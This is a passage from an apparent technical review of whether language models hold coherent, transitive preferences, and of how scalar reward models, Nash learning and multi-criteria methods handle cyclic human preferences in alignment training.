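For each ladder and fixed statement, the researchers plotted how often the model chose each step. The curves tended to rise, but on average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of them never fell from one step to the next. The models could still identify the better step, choosing the higher of two steps on the same ladder 97.3% of the time. A step's position on the ladder also helped to predict held-out choices.

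MINT's slides, *Incoherent Values?*, describe every dip as a preference cycle, which is too strong. Suppose a model nearly always prefers step 5 to step 4, and chooses step 4 over the alligator 90% of the time but step 5 over it only 80% of the time. Its majority choices still fit the ranking "step 5, step 4, alligator". The dip violates strong stochastic transitivity, but a cycle would require step 4 to beat the alligator and step 5 to lose to it. The headline scores don't distinguish dips that cross below 50% from those that don't.

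Even so, a mixture of rankings can't easily explain the dips. By the triangle inequality, a mixture that gives 90% and 80% in this example must put step 4 above step 5 at least 10% of the time, but the models rarely preferred the lower of two steps in direct comparisons.

The score also rewards some uninformative behaviour. A model that always picks the fixed statement passes because its curve is flat at zero and so never falls. A model that always answers "A" also passes, because averaging the two orders gives a flat curve at one half.

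The results don't support Mazeika and colleagues' claim about scale. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 41.3%, the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 54.1%, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0%. But this is weak evidence about size itself because, as Ajayi and colleagues point out, developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones.

They also argue that random noise would affect all subjects equally, whereas the models did much worse on religion and personal freedom than on animal life. These comparisons are based on one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species. Noise also has more effect when two options are close in value, so it needn't affect all subjects equally.

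### Base models and tuned models

Developers make a chat model by further training a base model, which has only learned to continue text. If that training makes choices less coherent, the chat model should do worse than its base model on the same test.

The transitivity benchmark by Song and colleagues allows this comparison for five pairs of Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model chose between gambles from five sets of five, including Tversky's. The researchers presented each pair of gambles in both orders and six formats, with ten random seeds, for 60,000 choices in total. They calculated 600 Bayes factors, half for weak stochastic transitivity and half for a mixture of rankings.

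Only 11 of the 600 tests gave substantial evidence against transitivity. All 11 came from Chat or Instruct versions, and seven came from one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. Ten failed the mixture condition and one failed the weak version. Six of the 11 occurred in a single format, in which prizes had a dollar sign and chances were percentages. The other tuned models had four failures in 240 tests.

The base models' lack of transitivity violations may be weak evidence about their preferences. A model that always chose the gamble listed first would choose each gamble in a pair in exactly 10 of 20 answers, once the two orders are combined. Its Bayes factor for the weak version would be 1, which is inconclusive. Its Bayes factor for the mixture would be close to the maximum of about 20, because choice probabilities near one half fit a mixture easily. The base models showed a similar pattern, with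 consistently higher Bayes factors for the mixture than for the weak version.

Song and colleagues say they can't determine what caused the violations. They suggest that fine-tuning may have made the answers more variable, but more random answers would make the conditions easier to satisfy, as a higher temperature does. A more likely explanation is that tuned models answer more decisively, which makes their inconsistencies large enough to detect.

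The design can't isolate the effect of preference tuning either. Chat and Instruct models have also learned to imitate example answers, and the researchers didn't test them between that training and preference tuning. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently for the two kinds of model, since the tuned models use markers for the user's and assistant's turns.

Ajayi and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Only 10.1% of curves from the base version of GLM-4.5 had no dip, compared with 79.5% for the tuned version without reasoning. But they used token probabilities for the base model and counted answers for the tuned one. Token probabilities almost never tie, so even a fall of a tenth of a percentage point counts as a dip. Counted answers at temperature 0 often tie at 0 or 20 out of 20, and a tie doesn't count as a dip. The base model's curves still had a statistically significant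 upward trend in 87.4% of cases, so much of the gap could come from the difference in measurement.

### Evidence for several rankings

Chawla and colleagues argue that a language model holds several coherent rankings and that its choices look incoherent because they mix them. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each:

- which of two jokes is funnier
- which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice
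- which of two US cities has more people
- which of two isotopes has the longer half-life

Every model compared all 1,225 pairs in each task, in both orders and with four prompts. Two of the prompts gave the model a role, such as professional comedian.

In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

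The researchers used the bootstrap test described earlier to check whether noise around one set of scores could explain such patterns. The observed shortfall from strong stochastic transitivity was significantly larger than the simulated one in nearly all 28 combinations of model and task. When they repeated the test separately for each prompt and order, the difference was significant every time. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points (Qwen 3.6 35B on cities) to 9 points (OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas).

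This rejects one ranking with independent, identically distributed noise, but not random utility models in general, which include mixtures of rankings.

The researchers then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models. For each answer, the mixture picks component k with probability π_k and chooses A over B with probability

α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) σ(θ_A,k − θ_B,k).

Here θ_A,k is A's score in component k, and α_k is the share of that component's choices that are coin tosses. The effective number of components is e raised to the entropy of the weights π_k, which is −Σ π_k log π_k. It is 1 when a single component has all the weight and 2 when two share it equally. Human answers to the car dilemmas gave weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, for an effective number of 2.57. Choices in the largest component protected children and pregnant women, while those in the next largest protected doctors and executives.

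For the language models, the effective numbers were as follows. An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge well.

| Model | Car dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
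| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

The best evidence for the mixture is how well it predicts unseen choices. The researchers held back every comparison for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the models to the rest and predicted the missing choices. The mixture matched or beat a single Bradley–Terry model in most cases. Its advantage was largest on the car dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent on jokes and cities.

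Several rankings do not always reflect several sets of values. City populations have one correct order, yet four of the seven models needed two or more components. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two components and 41st in the largest one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and it does not seem to be a disagreement about values.

The mixture explanation does not account for every case in the table. In eight of the 28 cases the effective number is 1.00, although the noise test rejected a single ranking there too. For Gemma 4 on the car dilemmas, the typical excess shortfall was 3.3 percentage points, but the mixture reduced to one ranking. Something else must explain those violations, such as unequal noise or genuinely cyclic preferences. Chawla and colleagues compared the mixture only with single-ranking models. A model that allows cycles,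 such as the General Preference Model, might have predicted the missing choices just as well.

The mixture model also has no term for the prompt wording or the order of the options, so some components may correspond to wordings or positions rather than to separate sets of preferences.

### Evidence against several rankings

Wasson and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They asked five language models which of two acts was morally worse. Each act broke one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical well-being. In one act, someone set traps to kill stray cats, and in another, an ambassador joked abroad about the stupidity of Americans.

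The researchers used six levels of severity and kept the two orders separate, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total. Each set had 21 choice probabilities, which they read from the first token of the answer. They then tested three conditions on every set:

| Condition | Sets that passed |
|---|---|
| One ranking agrees with every majority choice | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking agrees with every choice at least 90% of the time | 8 of 60 |
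| Some mixture of rankings gives exactly these probabilities | 13 of 60 |

Models passed the first condition, weak stochastic transitivity, in 36 sets. If the majority choices were coin tosses, only 0.24% of sets would pass. GPT-5.2 did best, passing in 10 of its 12 sets, and it accounted for six of the eight passes at the 90% threshold. No model satisfied the mixture condition in more than five sets, and Llama 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash never did.

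The single rankings were unstable, though. Swapping the order of the acts changed the ranking or the pattern of violations for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. At one level of severity, Grok ranked physical harm as worst in one order and second least bad in the other.

When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models satisfied both the weak condition and the mixture condition. All four averages put physical harm first and disloyalty last, much as most people do. But Gemini's average satisfied the mixture condition when none of its 12 sets did. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking did not match the ranking in any individual set. Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artifact.

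### How both results can hold

The two studies used different models and asked different statistical questions:

| | Chawla and colleagues | Wasson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 50 per task | 7 moral principles |
| Answers | Repeated samples, after reasoning for some models | First-token probabilities, no reasoning |
| Wordings and orders | Pooled when fitting the mixture | One wording, each order separate |
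| Test of one ranking | One set of scores with independent noise | Agreement with majority choices |
| Test of several rankings | Better predictions than one ranking | Exact fit to all 21 probabilities |

Much of the conflict comes from two meanings of "one ranking". The second adviser from the earlier examples chose A over B and B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. These choices fail strong stochastic transitivity, so they would count against a single ranking in Chawla and colleagues' test. But the majority choice in every pair fits the ranking ABC, so they would count in favour of a single ranking in Wasson and colleagues' test.

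The tests for several rankings differ just as much. A mixture of rankings can improve predictions without fitting exactly, but a set fails an exact test even if it misses by a small margin. Wasson and colleagues don't report how far the 47 failing sets were from the nearest mixture.

Order effects could explain some of the remaining conflict. Suppose a model gives A, B and C scores of 0, 2 and 4 on the log-odds scale, and adds a bonus of 4 to whichever option comes first. A tester who lists each pair alphabetically, and then reverses the order, would find these probabilities:

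| Order | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical | 88% | 88% | 50% |
| Reversed | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Average | 44% | 44% | 25% |

In alphabetical order, the choices pass the weak condition, but no mixture fits them because 0.88 + 0.88 − 0.50 = 1.26, above the limit of 1. The average passes both the weak and mixture conditions. Wasson and colleagues found this pattern, and a model with one set of scores and a preference for the first position produces it.

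The example also shows that Chawla and colleagues' control doesn't rule out order effects, because a constant bonus for the first position can produce violations of strong stochastic transitivity within a fixed order. Averaging the two orders removes violations caused by such a bonus, so the bonus alone can't explain the ones in their pooled data. But the pooled data also combine four prompts, and a model may rank the items differently under each. An order effect and a prompt effect together could produce the violations in both the fixed-order and the pooled data. Averaging the two orders within a single prompt would be a better check.

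To settle the matter, researchers should give the same language models the same 50 items and analyse each wording separately. They could apply the exact mixture test to subsets of seven items and report the distance to the nearest mixture. On the full set, they could compare how well three statistical models predict held-back pairs: one with a single ranking, one with several, and one that allows cycles. All three should include a term for position. Researchers could also test whether a mixture fitted to answers from one wording predicts answers to another. If a language model has several rankings, the same ones should reappear, perhaps with different weights. Collecting both first-token probabilities and answers after reasoning would show whether the results depend on the method of measurement.

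### What written reasoning changes

Wasson and colleagues turned reasoning off because they needed the probability of the first token. Ajayi and colleagues ran six models both ways. The table gives the share of curves that never fell and the share with a statistically significant upward trend:

| Model | No dips, reasoning off | No dips, reasoning on | Upward trend, off | Upward trend, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
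| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |

Reasoning increased the share of curves without dips for five of the six models. It also made upward trends less common in all six, which suggests that more curves became flat. A curve is flat when the model chooses the same side at every step, and flat curves have no dips, so they may account for some of the improvement. They probably don't explain all of it, because the GPT-5.4 models' gains of 17 to 33 points are larger than the fall in upward trends.

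Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, also found that language models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms of expected utility theory more often. They tested several model families on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Independence requires a preference between two gambles to stay the same when each is mixed with the same third gamble. The headline score combines all four axioms, so a higher score does not necessarily mean fewer cycles.

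For choices about money, arithmetic may account for much of the improvement. With reasoning on, the small model Qwen3-4B switched from a guaranteed payment to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payout exceeded the payment. A model that calculates each option's average payout and picks the highest will be transitive, whatever it would have chosen without the calculation.

The objective was also easy to change. When prompted to act as a frightened person, Qwen3 almost never gambled, even when the gamble paid far more on average, but its compliance with the axioms fell only modestly.

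The reasoning doesn't always determine the answer, either. In one transcript, a Qwen3 model was asked to choose between receiving $20 and $30. Its reasoning concluded that it should answer "Indifferent" because it can't receive money, but its final answer was the $30.

### Whether stated prices fit one utility function

A model can rank options consistently and still give inconsistent answers about how much better one is than another. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Each prompt described a customer's tastes, so the model was judging the customer's preferences rather than expressing its own.

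The researchers asked for prices in two ways. In the first, they asked for the most the customer would pay for an item. In the second, they presented two items with listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the customer indifferent between the two.

Suppose a model estimates that the customer would pay up to $400 for flight A and $450 for flight B, and the listed prices are $300 and $380. The customer would gain $100 from A and $70 from B, so B would have to be $30 cheaper to match A. If the model's third answer is that B could cost $20 more and still match A, no set of dollar values fits all three answers. The first two answers favor booking A, but the third favors B.

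Six models answered 300 such questions 15 times each. For each domain and customer description, Ford and colleagues gave each item the dollar value that best fit the answers, assuming only that paying a dollar more always lowers utility by one dollar. They tested whether the average answers still differed from the answers those values predicted by more than chance. Because the test uses averages, random variation between answers can't explain a significant misfit.

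No model passed. For five models, the fit failed for all nine combinations of domain and description, and for Qwen 3.6 27B it failed for four. The table shows the typical error of the best fit as a percentage of listed prices. The last two columns compare the two kinds of question on 48 pairs of offers:

| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Pairs with a significant mismatch | Pairs where the preferred offer reversed |
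|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 20 | 1 |

Qwen had the largest errors on hotels, so its answers probably varied too much for the test to detect many mismatches. Its smaller number of mismatches therefore doesn't show that it is the most coherent model.

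Most mismatches changed the size of a preference without reversing it. The errors for flights and apartments were also fairly small. They might not matter to someone who only needs to know which offer is better, but they matter more to a program that adds up or trades off the stated amounts.

Ford and colleagues also compared the models' direct answers with sums of their other answers. If B is worth $20 more than A, and C is worth $30 more than B, then C should be worth $50 more than A. Between 6% and 69% of these comparisons failed, depending on the model, but the failures rarely reversed which offer was better. The models were therefore more consistent within one kind of question than between the two kinds.

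The test assumes that a dollar always has the same value, so a coherent customer could also fail it if that assumption is wrong. For example, someone with a fixed budget may care more about each extra dollar as the price approaches their limit. The researchers didn't ask people the same questions, and people's stated prices also depend on how they are asked.

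## Fitting one reward to preferences that contain cycles

When developers train a scalar reward model on cyclic preferences, the model's ranking still contains no cycle, so it cannot predict all the labels correctly.

### When a matching reward exists

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu and colleagues prove, as mentioned earlier, that when there are no ties, a scalar reward can match every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle, known as a Condorcet cycle. A reward matches a preference if it scores the preferred response higher, by any margin.

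A scalar reward can match majority preferences only if they contain no cycle, because a scalar can't reproduce one. Conversely, suppose there is no cycle. If majorities prefer A to B and B to C, a majority must also prefer A to C, because the opposite preference would complete a cycle. Majority preference is therefore transitive, so the counting score described earlier matches it.

Checking sets of three is enough to tell whether preferences contain a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. The same argument reduces longer cycles to cycles of three.

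The theorem shows that a matching reward exists, but ordinary training may not find it. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, point out that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses as the Borda count does, by their total share of wins. Suppose 60% of labellers rank three responses ABC, the other 40% rank them BCA, and they compare every pair equally often. The majority preferences contain no cycle and fit the ranking ABC. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, for a total of 1.2. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for a total of 1.4. The fitted reward therefore puts B first, although a majority prefers A to B.

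### How likely cycles are

Liu and colleagues also prove that cycles become nearly certain as the number of responses grows. They assume that each of at least three labellers independently draws a strict ranking. If all rankings are equally likely, the probability of at least one cycle among n responses is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

Suppose three labellers each rank a set of responses at random. For any three responses, there are 216 combinations of the labellers' rankings, and 12 of them, or 1 in 18, produce a majority cycle. Thirty responses can be divided into ten separate triples. The triples are independent, so the chance that at least one contains a cycle is 1 − (17/18)^10, or 44%. With 300 responses and 100 triples, it is above 99%. The chance of a cycle anywhere among the responses is higher, because responses from different triples can also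 form cycles.

The paper also extends the result to responses that differ in popularity, because equally likely rankings are often unrealistic. Each response has a positive weight λ. A labeller fills in the ranking from the top, choosing among the remaining responses with probabilities proportional to their weights. Cycles still become nearly certain if all the weights stay between two fixed positive limits.

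This extension supports weaker conclusions about human preferences than it seems to. Under the weighted model, a randomly chosen labeller prefers A to B with probability λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with scores log λ, so a scalar reward fits the wider population perfectly. The cycles come from taking majority votes in a small panel. For a fixed list of responses with different weights, they become rare as the panel grows.

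The limits on the weights also restrict how much labellers can agree. If nearly everyone prefers correct answers to wrong ones, few cycles will contain both. Under the theorem, even one cycle among hundreds of responses is a failure, though a reward could still match the majority preference for almost every pair.

### What the best fit looks like

If labellers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time, and compare each pair equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Each response beats one rival two-thirds of the time and the other one-third of the time, so its win rates add up to 1. Equal scores predict ½ + ½, which is also 1.

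Its average loss is −log ½, or 0.693 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). A model that predicted the true probabilities would have a loss of

−⅔ log ⅔ − ⅓ log ⅓ = 0.637.

The cycle therefore costs the scalar model about 0.057 nats per comparison. A weaker cycle, with probabilities of 55%, would cost only 0.005.

Like those of any Bradley–Terry model, these predictions pass every transitivity test, so the conflict shows up only in the fit error. Even there it is easy to miss, because labellers who tossed a coin for every pair would produce the same equal scores and the same loss of 0.693. To distinguish the two cases, a developer could collect several labels for each pair, or train a pairwise preference model. With enough data, the pairwise model could lower the loss to 0.637 for the cycle but not for the coin tosses.

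If one of the three pairs is missing from the data, the model can fit the other two exactly. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) uses such a cycle to show how much the fitted reward depends on which pairs labellers see. With only A–B and B–C comparisons, the model scores A log 2 above B and B log 2 above C, so it predicts that labellers prefer A to C 80% of the time, when they actually prefer C 67% of the time. If A–B is missing instead, B scores highest, and if B–C is missing, C does. A training set with one pair of responses per prompt never includes all three comparisons for the same prompt, so it offers no direct evidence of a cycle.

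### Separating two kinds of loss

Two responses tie if the network represents them internally by the same list of numbers, called an *embedding*. Dong and colleagues use this fact to split a reward's excess loss, which is its loss above that of a model with the true probabilities:

excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost.

Both parts are calculated using the labellers' preferences, averaged over all the responses that the embedding doesn't distinguish. The embedding loss is the average KL divergence of the true probabilities from these averages, and measures what the model loses by treating different responses as the same. The agreement loss is the average KL divergence of the averaged preferences from the model's predictions. Any agreement loss that remains with the best possible scores comes from preferences that no scalar reward can reproduce. The same split applies to DPO's implicit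 reward.

If every response in the two-thirds cycle has its own embedding, the embedding loss is zero and the whole 0.057 is agreement cost. Now suppose A and C share an embedding. B loses to A two-thirds of the time and beats C two-thirds of the time, so on average it wins half its comparisons with the two. Equal scores fit these averages perfectly, so the agreement cost falls to zero and the embedding loss rises to 0.057. The labellers are as inconsistent as before, but the model can no longer represent the difference between A and C.

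Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound:

excess loss ≥ 2e + (ℓ²/2) × P, where ℓ = log((1 + 2δ) / (1 − 2δ)).

Here e is the mean squared difference between the true and averaged probabilities. P is the weighted probability that three randomly drawn responses form a cycle in the averaged preferences, with each link having a probability of at least ½ + δ. Each cycle is weighted by the smallest value of p(1 − p) among its three links. The bound applies to rewards whose predictions are no more extreme than the averaged preferences.

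For the two-thirds cycle with separate embeddings, e is zero and δ can be 1/6, which gives a bound of 0.012. The two responses in each of the paper's comparisons are drawn independently, so a third of the pairs contain the same response twice and add no loss. These pairs lower the actual excess loss from 0.057 to 0.038, about three times the bound.

When an embedding gains new distinctions and keeps all the old ones, e can only fall and the paper's lower limit on P can only rise. In experiments with synthetic preferences and with human judgments of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the embeddings grew. The total was often lowest at an intermediate size, and Dong and colleagues conclude that the largest embedding can be worse than a smaller one.

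That conclusion doesn't follow from the split. If the richer embedding keeps every old distinction, it can still produce all the old scores, so the lowest achievable loss on the same comparisons can't rise. Any increase in the total must come from something else, such as a fitting procedure that stopped short of the minimum. In the DPO experiments, the total could rise because the researchers averaged a fixed policy's implicit rewards instead of refitting them. For the human data, they used off-the-shelf sentence encoders, not reward models trained from language models.

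The split is still useful for choosing a remedy. A larger network can reduce the embedding loss, but once the network distinguishes all the responses, making it larger won't reduce the loss from the cycle.

### When a reward reverses a unanimous preference

A fitted reward can also rank responses wrongly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. A linear reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, such as the numbers in a fixed embedding. Ge, Halpern and colleagues showed in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that such a reward can score B above A even when every labeller prefers A.

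Hollender and Kraiczy explain how this happens. A version of the example has three responses with two features each: A = (2, 1), B = (1, 1) and C = (0, 0). Two-thirds of labellers like both features and rank the responses by their sum, so they put A first, then B, then C. The other third want as little of the first feature as possible, so they rank the responses in the opposite order. The Bradley–Terry fit gives the first feature a weight of about 0.47 and the second a weight of zero.

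Suppose we add a near-copy of each response, with the copy of C at (−0.001, 0.002). The copy has a higher total than C and less of the first feature, so every labeller prefers it to C. The new responses barely change the fitted weights, so the reward still depends almost entirely on the first feature and scores the copy below C. This happens because ranking two nearly identical responses correctly hardly affects the loss, while the disputed comparisons between distant responses affect it a lot.

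If the reward could give every response any score, this wouldn't happen with complete comparisons. A response that everyone prefers to another also has a larger total share of wins, so the Bradley–Terry fit would score it higher. A larger model might therefore help, but Hollender and Kraiczy prove that no fixed polynomial degree is enough for every dataset, and neither is any fixed width for a network with one hidden layer and bounded weights. They conjecture that the same is true of transformers, the networks behind language models.

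A larger model might still fix the failure on a particular dataset, because the failing datasets in these proofs grow with the model. The dataset for polynomials of degree d has d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10.

Choosing better comparisons for the training data can also help. The difference between two responses' features has a direction and a length. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that if these differences cover all directions evenly and have the same length, a fitted linear reward respects every unanimous preference, even on pairs outside the training data. The proof assumes that each labeller's preferences are linear and that at least two labellers have different preferences. Covering all directions evenly is not enough if the lengths vary.

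Under these ideal conditions, the reward can still contradict a majority. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is always a fault. With two groups of labellers, a rule that always followed the majority would switch entirely from one group's preferences to the other's when the first group's share fell from 51% to 49%.

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measured these failures on real rankings. In their data, groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic under discussion. For samples of 500 topics, they compared a linear Bradley–Terry reward with a linear reward that they fitted specifically to avoid reversals:

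| Preferences reversed | Bradley–Terry | Fitted to avoid reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Other majorities | 22.71% | 1.72% |

Another linear reward avoids most of the reversals, so the linear form can't be their main cause. Most must come from the Bradley–Terry objective or from how the researchers optimised it. They counted reversals on the same statements they used for fitting, so the second reward's advantage might be smaller on new statements.

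### Nash learning

Some developers avoid scalar rewards and train the policy directly against a pairwise preference model. Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, does this through a game between two policies. The aim is to maximize a policy's lowest win rate against any opponent, usually with KL penalties that keep both policies near a starting model.

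In the two-thirds cycle, a policy that always produces A wins a third of the time against one that always produces C. A policy that produces each response a third of the time wins half the time against any opponent. These shares change if the groups of labellers differ in size. If 40% rank the responses ABC, 35% BCA and 25% CAB, the solution without KL penalties produces A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%.

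Liu and colleagues prove that if a majority prefers one response to each of the others, the Nash solution always produces that response, even when the others form a cycle. They argue that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences because, under their assumptions about labellers, such a winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows. But the variety in the policy's responses comes from the lack of a winner. If 51% of labellers prefer A to everything else, the policy always produces A, whatever the other 49% want.

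Pásztor and colleagues compared Nash learning with standard reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. The Nash policy won 72.1% of comparisons with the original model, and the standard policy won 59.3%. The Nash policy also won 60.7% of direct comparisons with the standard policy. The preference model that guided the training also picked the winners, so these results show that Nash learning was better at optimizing for that model's preferences, and people might judge the responses differently.

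The paper's own method trains a leader, which produces a response, and a follower, which takes that response as input and is trained to produce a preferred one. In the two-thirds cycle, the leader's response and two rounds of follower responses always include all three possible responses, whereas three independent draws from the Nash policy include a particular user's favourite only 70% of the time. In the experiment, the follower beat the Nash policy in 59.4% of comparisons, but it requires generating a second response.

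### Do preference models that allow cycles score better?

Huang and colleagues compared the Bradley–Terry model, the General Preference Model and their own hybrid reward-cyclic model, which adds a scalar reward to the General Preference Model's circles. They trained all three kinds of model on the same comparisons and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a model usually has to pick the best of four responses. The table gives average accuracy for models built from two language models:

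| Preference model | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General Preference Model, one circle | 55.32% | 70.08% |
| General Preference Model, two circles | 56.40% | 69.69% |
| Hybrid, one circle | 57.63% | 70.95% |
| Hybrid, two circles | 57.12% | 70.67% |

With Llama, allowing cycles made almost no difference on its own. The hybrid scored 0.85 points higher than Bradley–Terry, but this is weak evidence of an improvement. When Huang and colleagues removed individual components from the Llama hybrids, the scores ranged from 69.98% to 71.25%, and the highest score came from a version missing a component.

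The near-tie doesn't show that human preferences are free of cycles. RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a model scores good responses above bad ones. A scalar reward can do that perfectly, so a model that can also represent cycles has little chance to do better.

The hybrid's small gain doesn't show that cycles are present either. Its circular part captures nothing but cycles if the responses' positions average to the centre of the circle. In one trained Gemma hybrid, the average position was (0.13, −0.51), so the circular part had probably also learned some of the ordinary ranking. Its contribution to the score therefore doesn't measure how cyclic the preferences are.

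The models differed clearly when Huang and colleagues built cycles into synthetic labels, with three responses forming a cycle and a fourth beating them all. The General Preference Model with one circle failed to learn the cycle, and the hybrids reached higher final accuracy than the version with two circles. The extra flexibility is useful if the data contain strong cycles, but we can't tell from the benchmark whether real data do.

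A better test would collect several labels for every pair among three responses to each prompt, then compare how well scalar and pairwise models predict held-out labels. For the two-thirds cycle, a pairwise model could reach 67% accuracy, while the best single ranking would reach 56%.

### Keeping several criteria separate

Some cycles arise because a judge combines several criteria, such as accuracy, brevity and tone in the earlier example. *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the criteria separate and trains the policy to improve on whichever one it currently does worst on. The method builds on David Blackwell's 1956 work on games with several payoffs.

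An AI judge first compared responses to 100 prompts, each with a checklist of requirements. The judge produced fewer cycles when it assessed each item separately than when it gave one verdict for the whole checklist, but some cycles remained. Conflicts between criteria may therefore cause some of the cycles, although single items may also be easier to judge.

Doing well on the worst criterion against every opponent is a harsh standard. In the example with accuracy, brevity and tone, the best policy produces A, B and C equally often. It still wins only one-sixth of the time on brevity against an opponent that always produces B, counting identical responses as half a win. Zhang and colleagues therefore penalise the opponent for moving away from a reference policy. With that penalty, a formula gives the opponent's best strategy, so they need to train only one policy.

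They tested the method, PROSPER, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One baseline combined the checklist scores into a weighted average, and another used PROSPER with a single verdict for the whole checklist. An AI judge scored the results on two benchmarks:

| Policy | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.4 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| Weighted average of scores | 42.5 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
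| PROSPER, single verdict | 44.2 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| PROSPER, separate criteria | 49.2 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

Judging each criterion separately improved the Arena-Hard score by 5 points over a single verdict but made little difference on AlpacaEval. Separate verdicts also give the policy more detailed feedback, which could explain the gain even if cycles did no harm. Researchers could measure the effect of cycles by removing them from the single verdicts before training and leaving everything else unchanged.

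## What a pass or a failure says about the underlying objective

A failed coherence test shows that at least one of several assumptions is false, but not which one. For GARP, the assumptions are that the model has one fixed objective, that it always picks the option that best serves it, and that it is choosing from the options the tester recorded. GPT-3.5's violations with reworded prices, for example, could mean that its objective changed with the wording, that it miscalculated, or that it misread the prices and so chose from different budgets than the ones recorded.

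### Finding the cause of a failure

The tester can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time:

| Possible cause | What the tester does | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Repeats each question many times, unchanged | Answers vary, and the violations fade as the repeats are averaged |
| Context dependence | Keeps the options and changes the wording, order or layout of the question | Choices are consistent within each context but conflict across contexts |
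| Several objectives | Keeps the context and asks about one criterion at a time | Choices are consistent on each criterion, and combining the criteria predicts the original violations |
| Poor search | Shows the model better options that it may have missed | The model switches to one of them |
| Mislabelled options | Uses exactly the same text for an option on every menu | The violations disappear |

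Averaging over repeated comparisons helps to distinguish noise from a mixture of rankings. If a mixture of three rankings produces a cycle in which each option beats the next two-thirds of the time, more repeats make the cycle clearer.

Krishnamurthy gives a formal test for noise as part of a method for inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring an objective from behaviour. The main application is using a drone to find out whether an enemy radar is maximising something. The method treats the drone's manoeuvres as prices and the radar's responses as purchases. Because the drone measures those responses imperfectly, the data may fail GARP even if the radar is a perfect maximiser.

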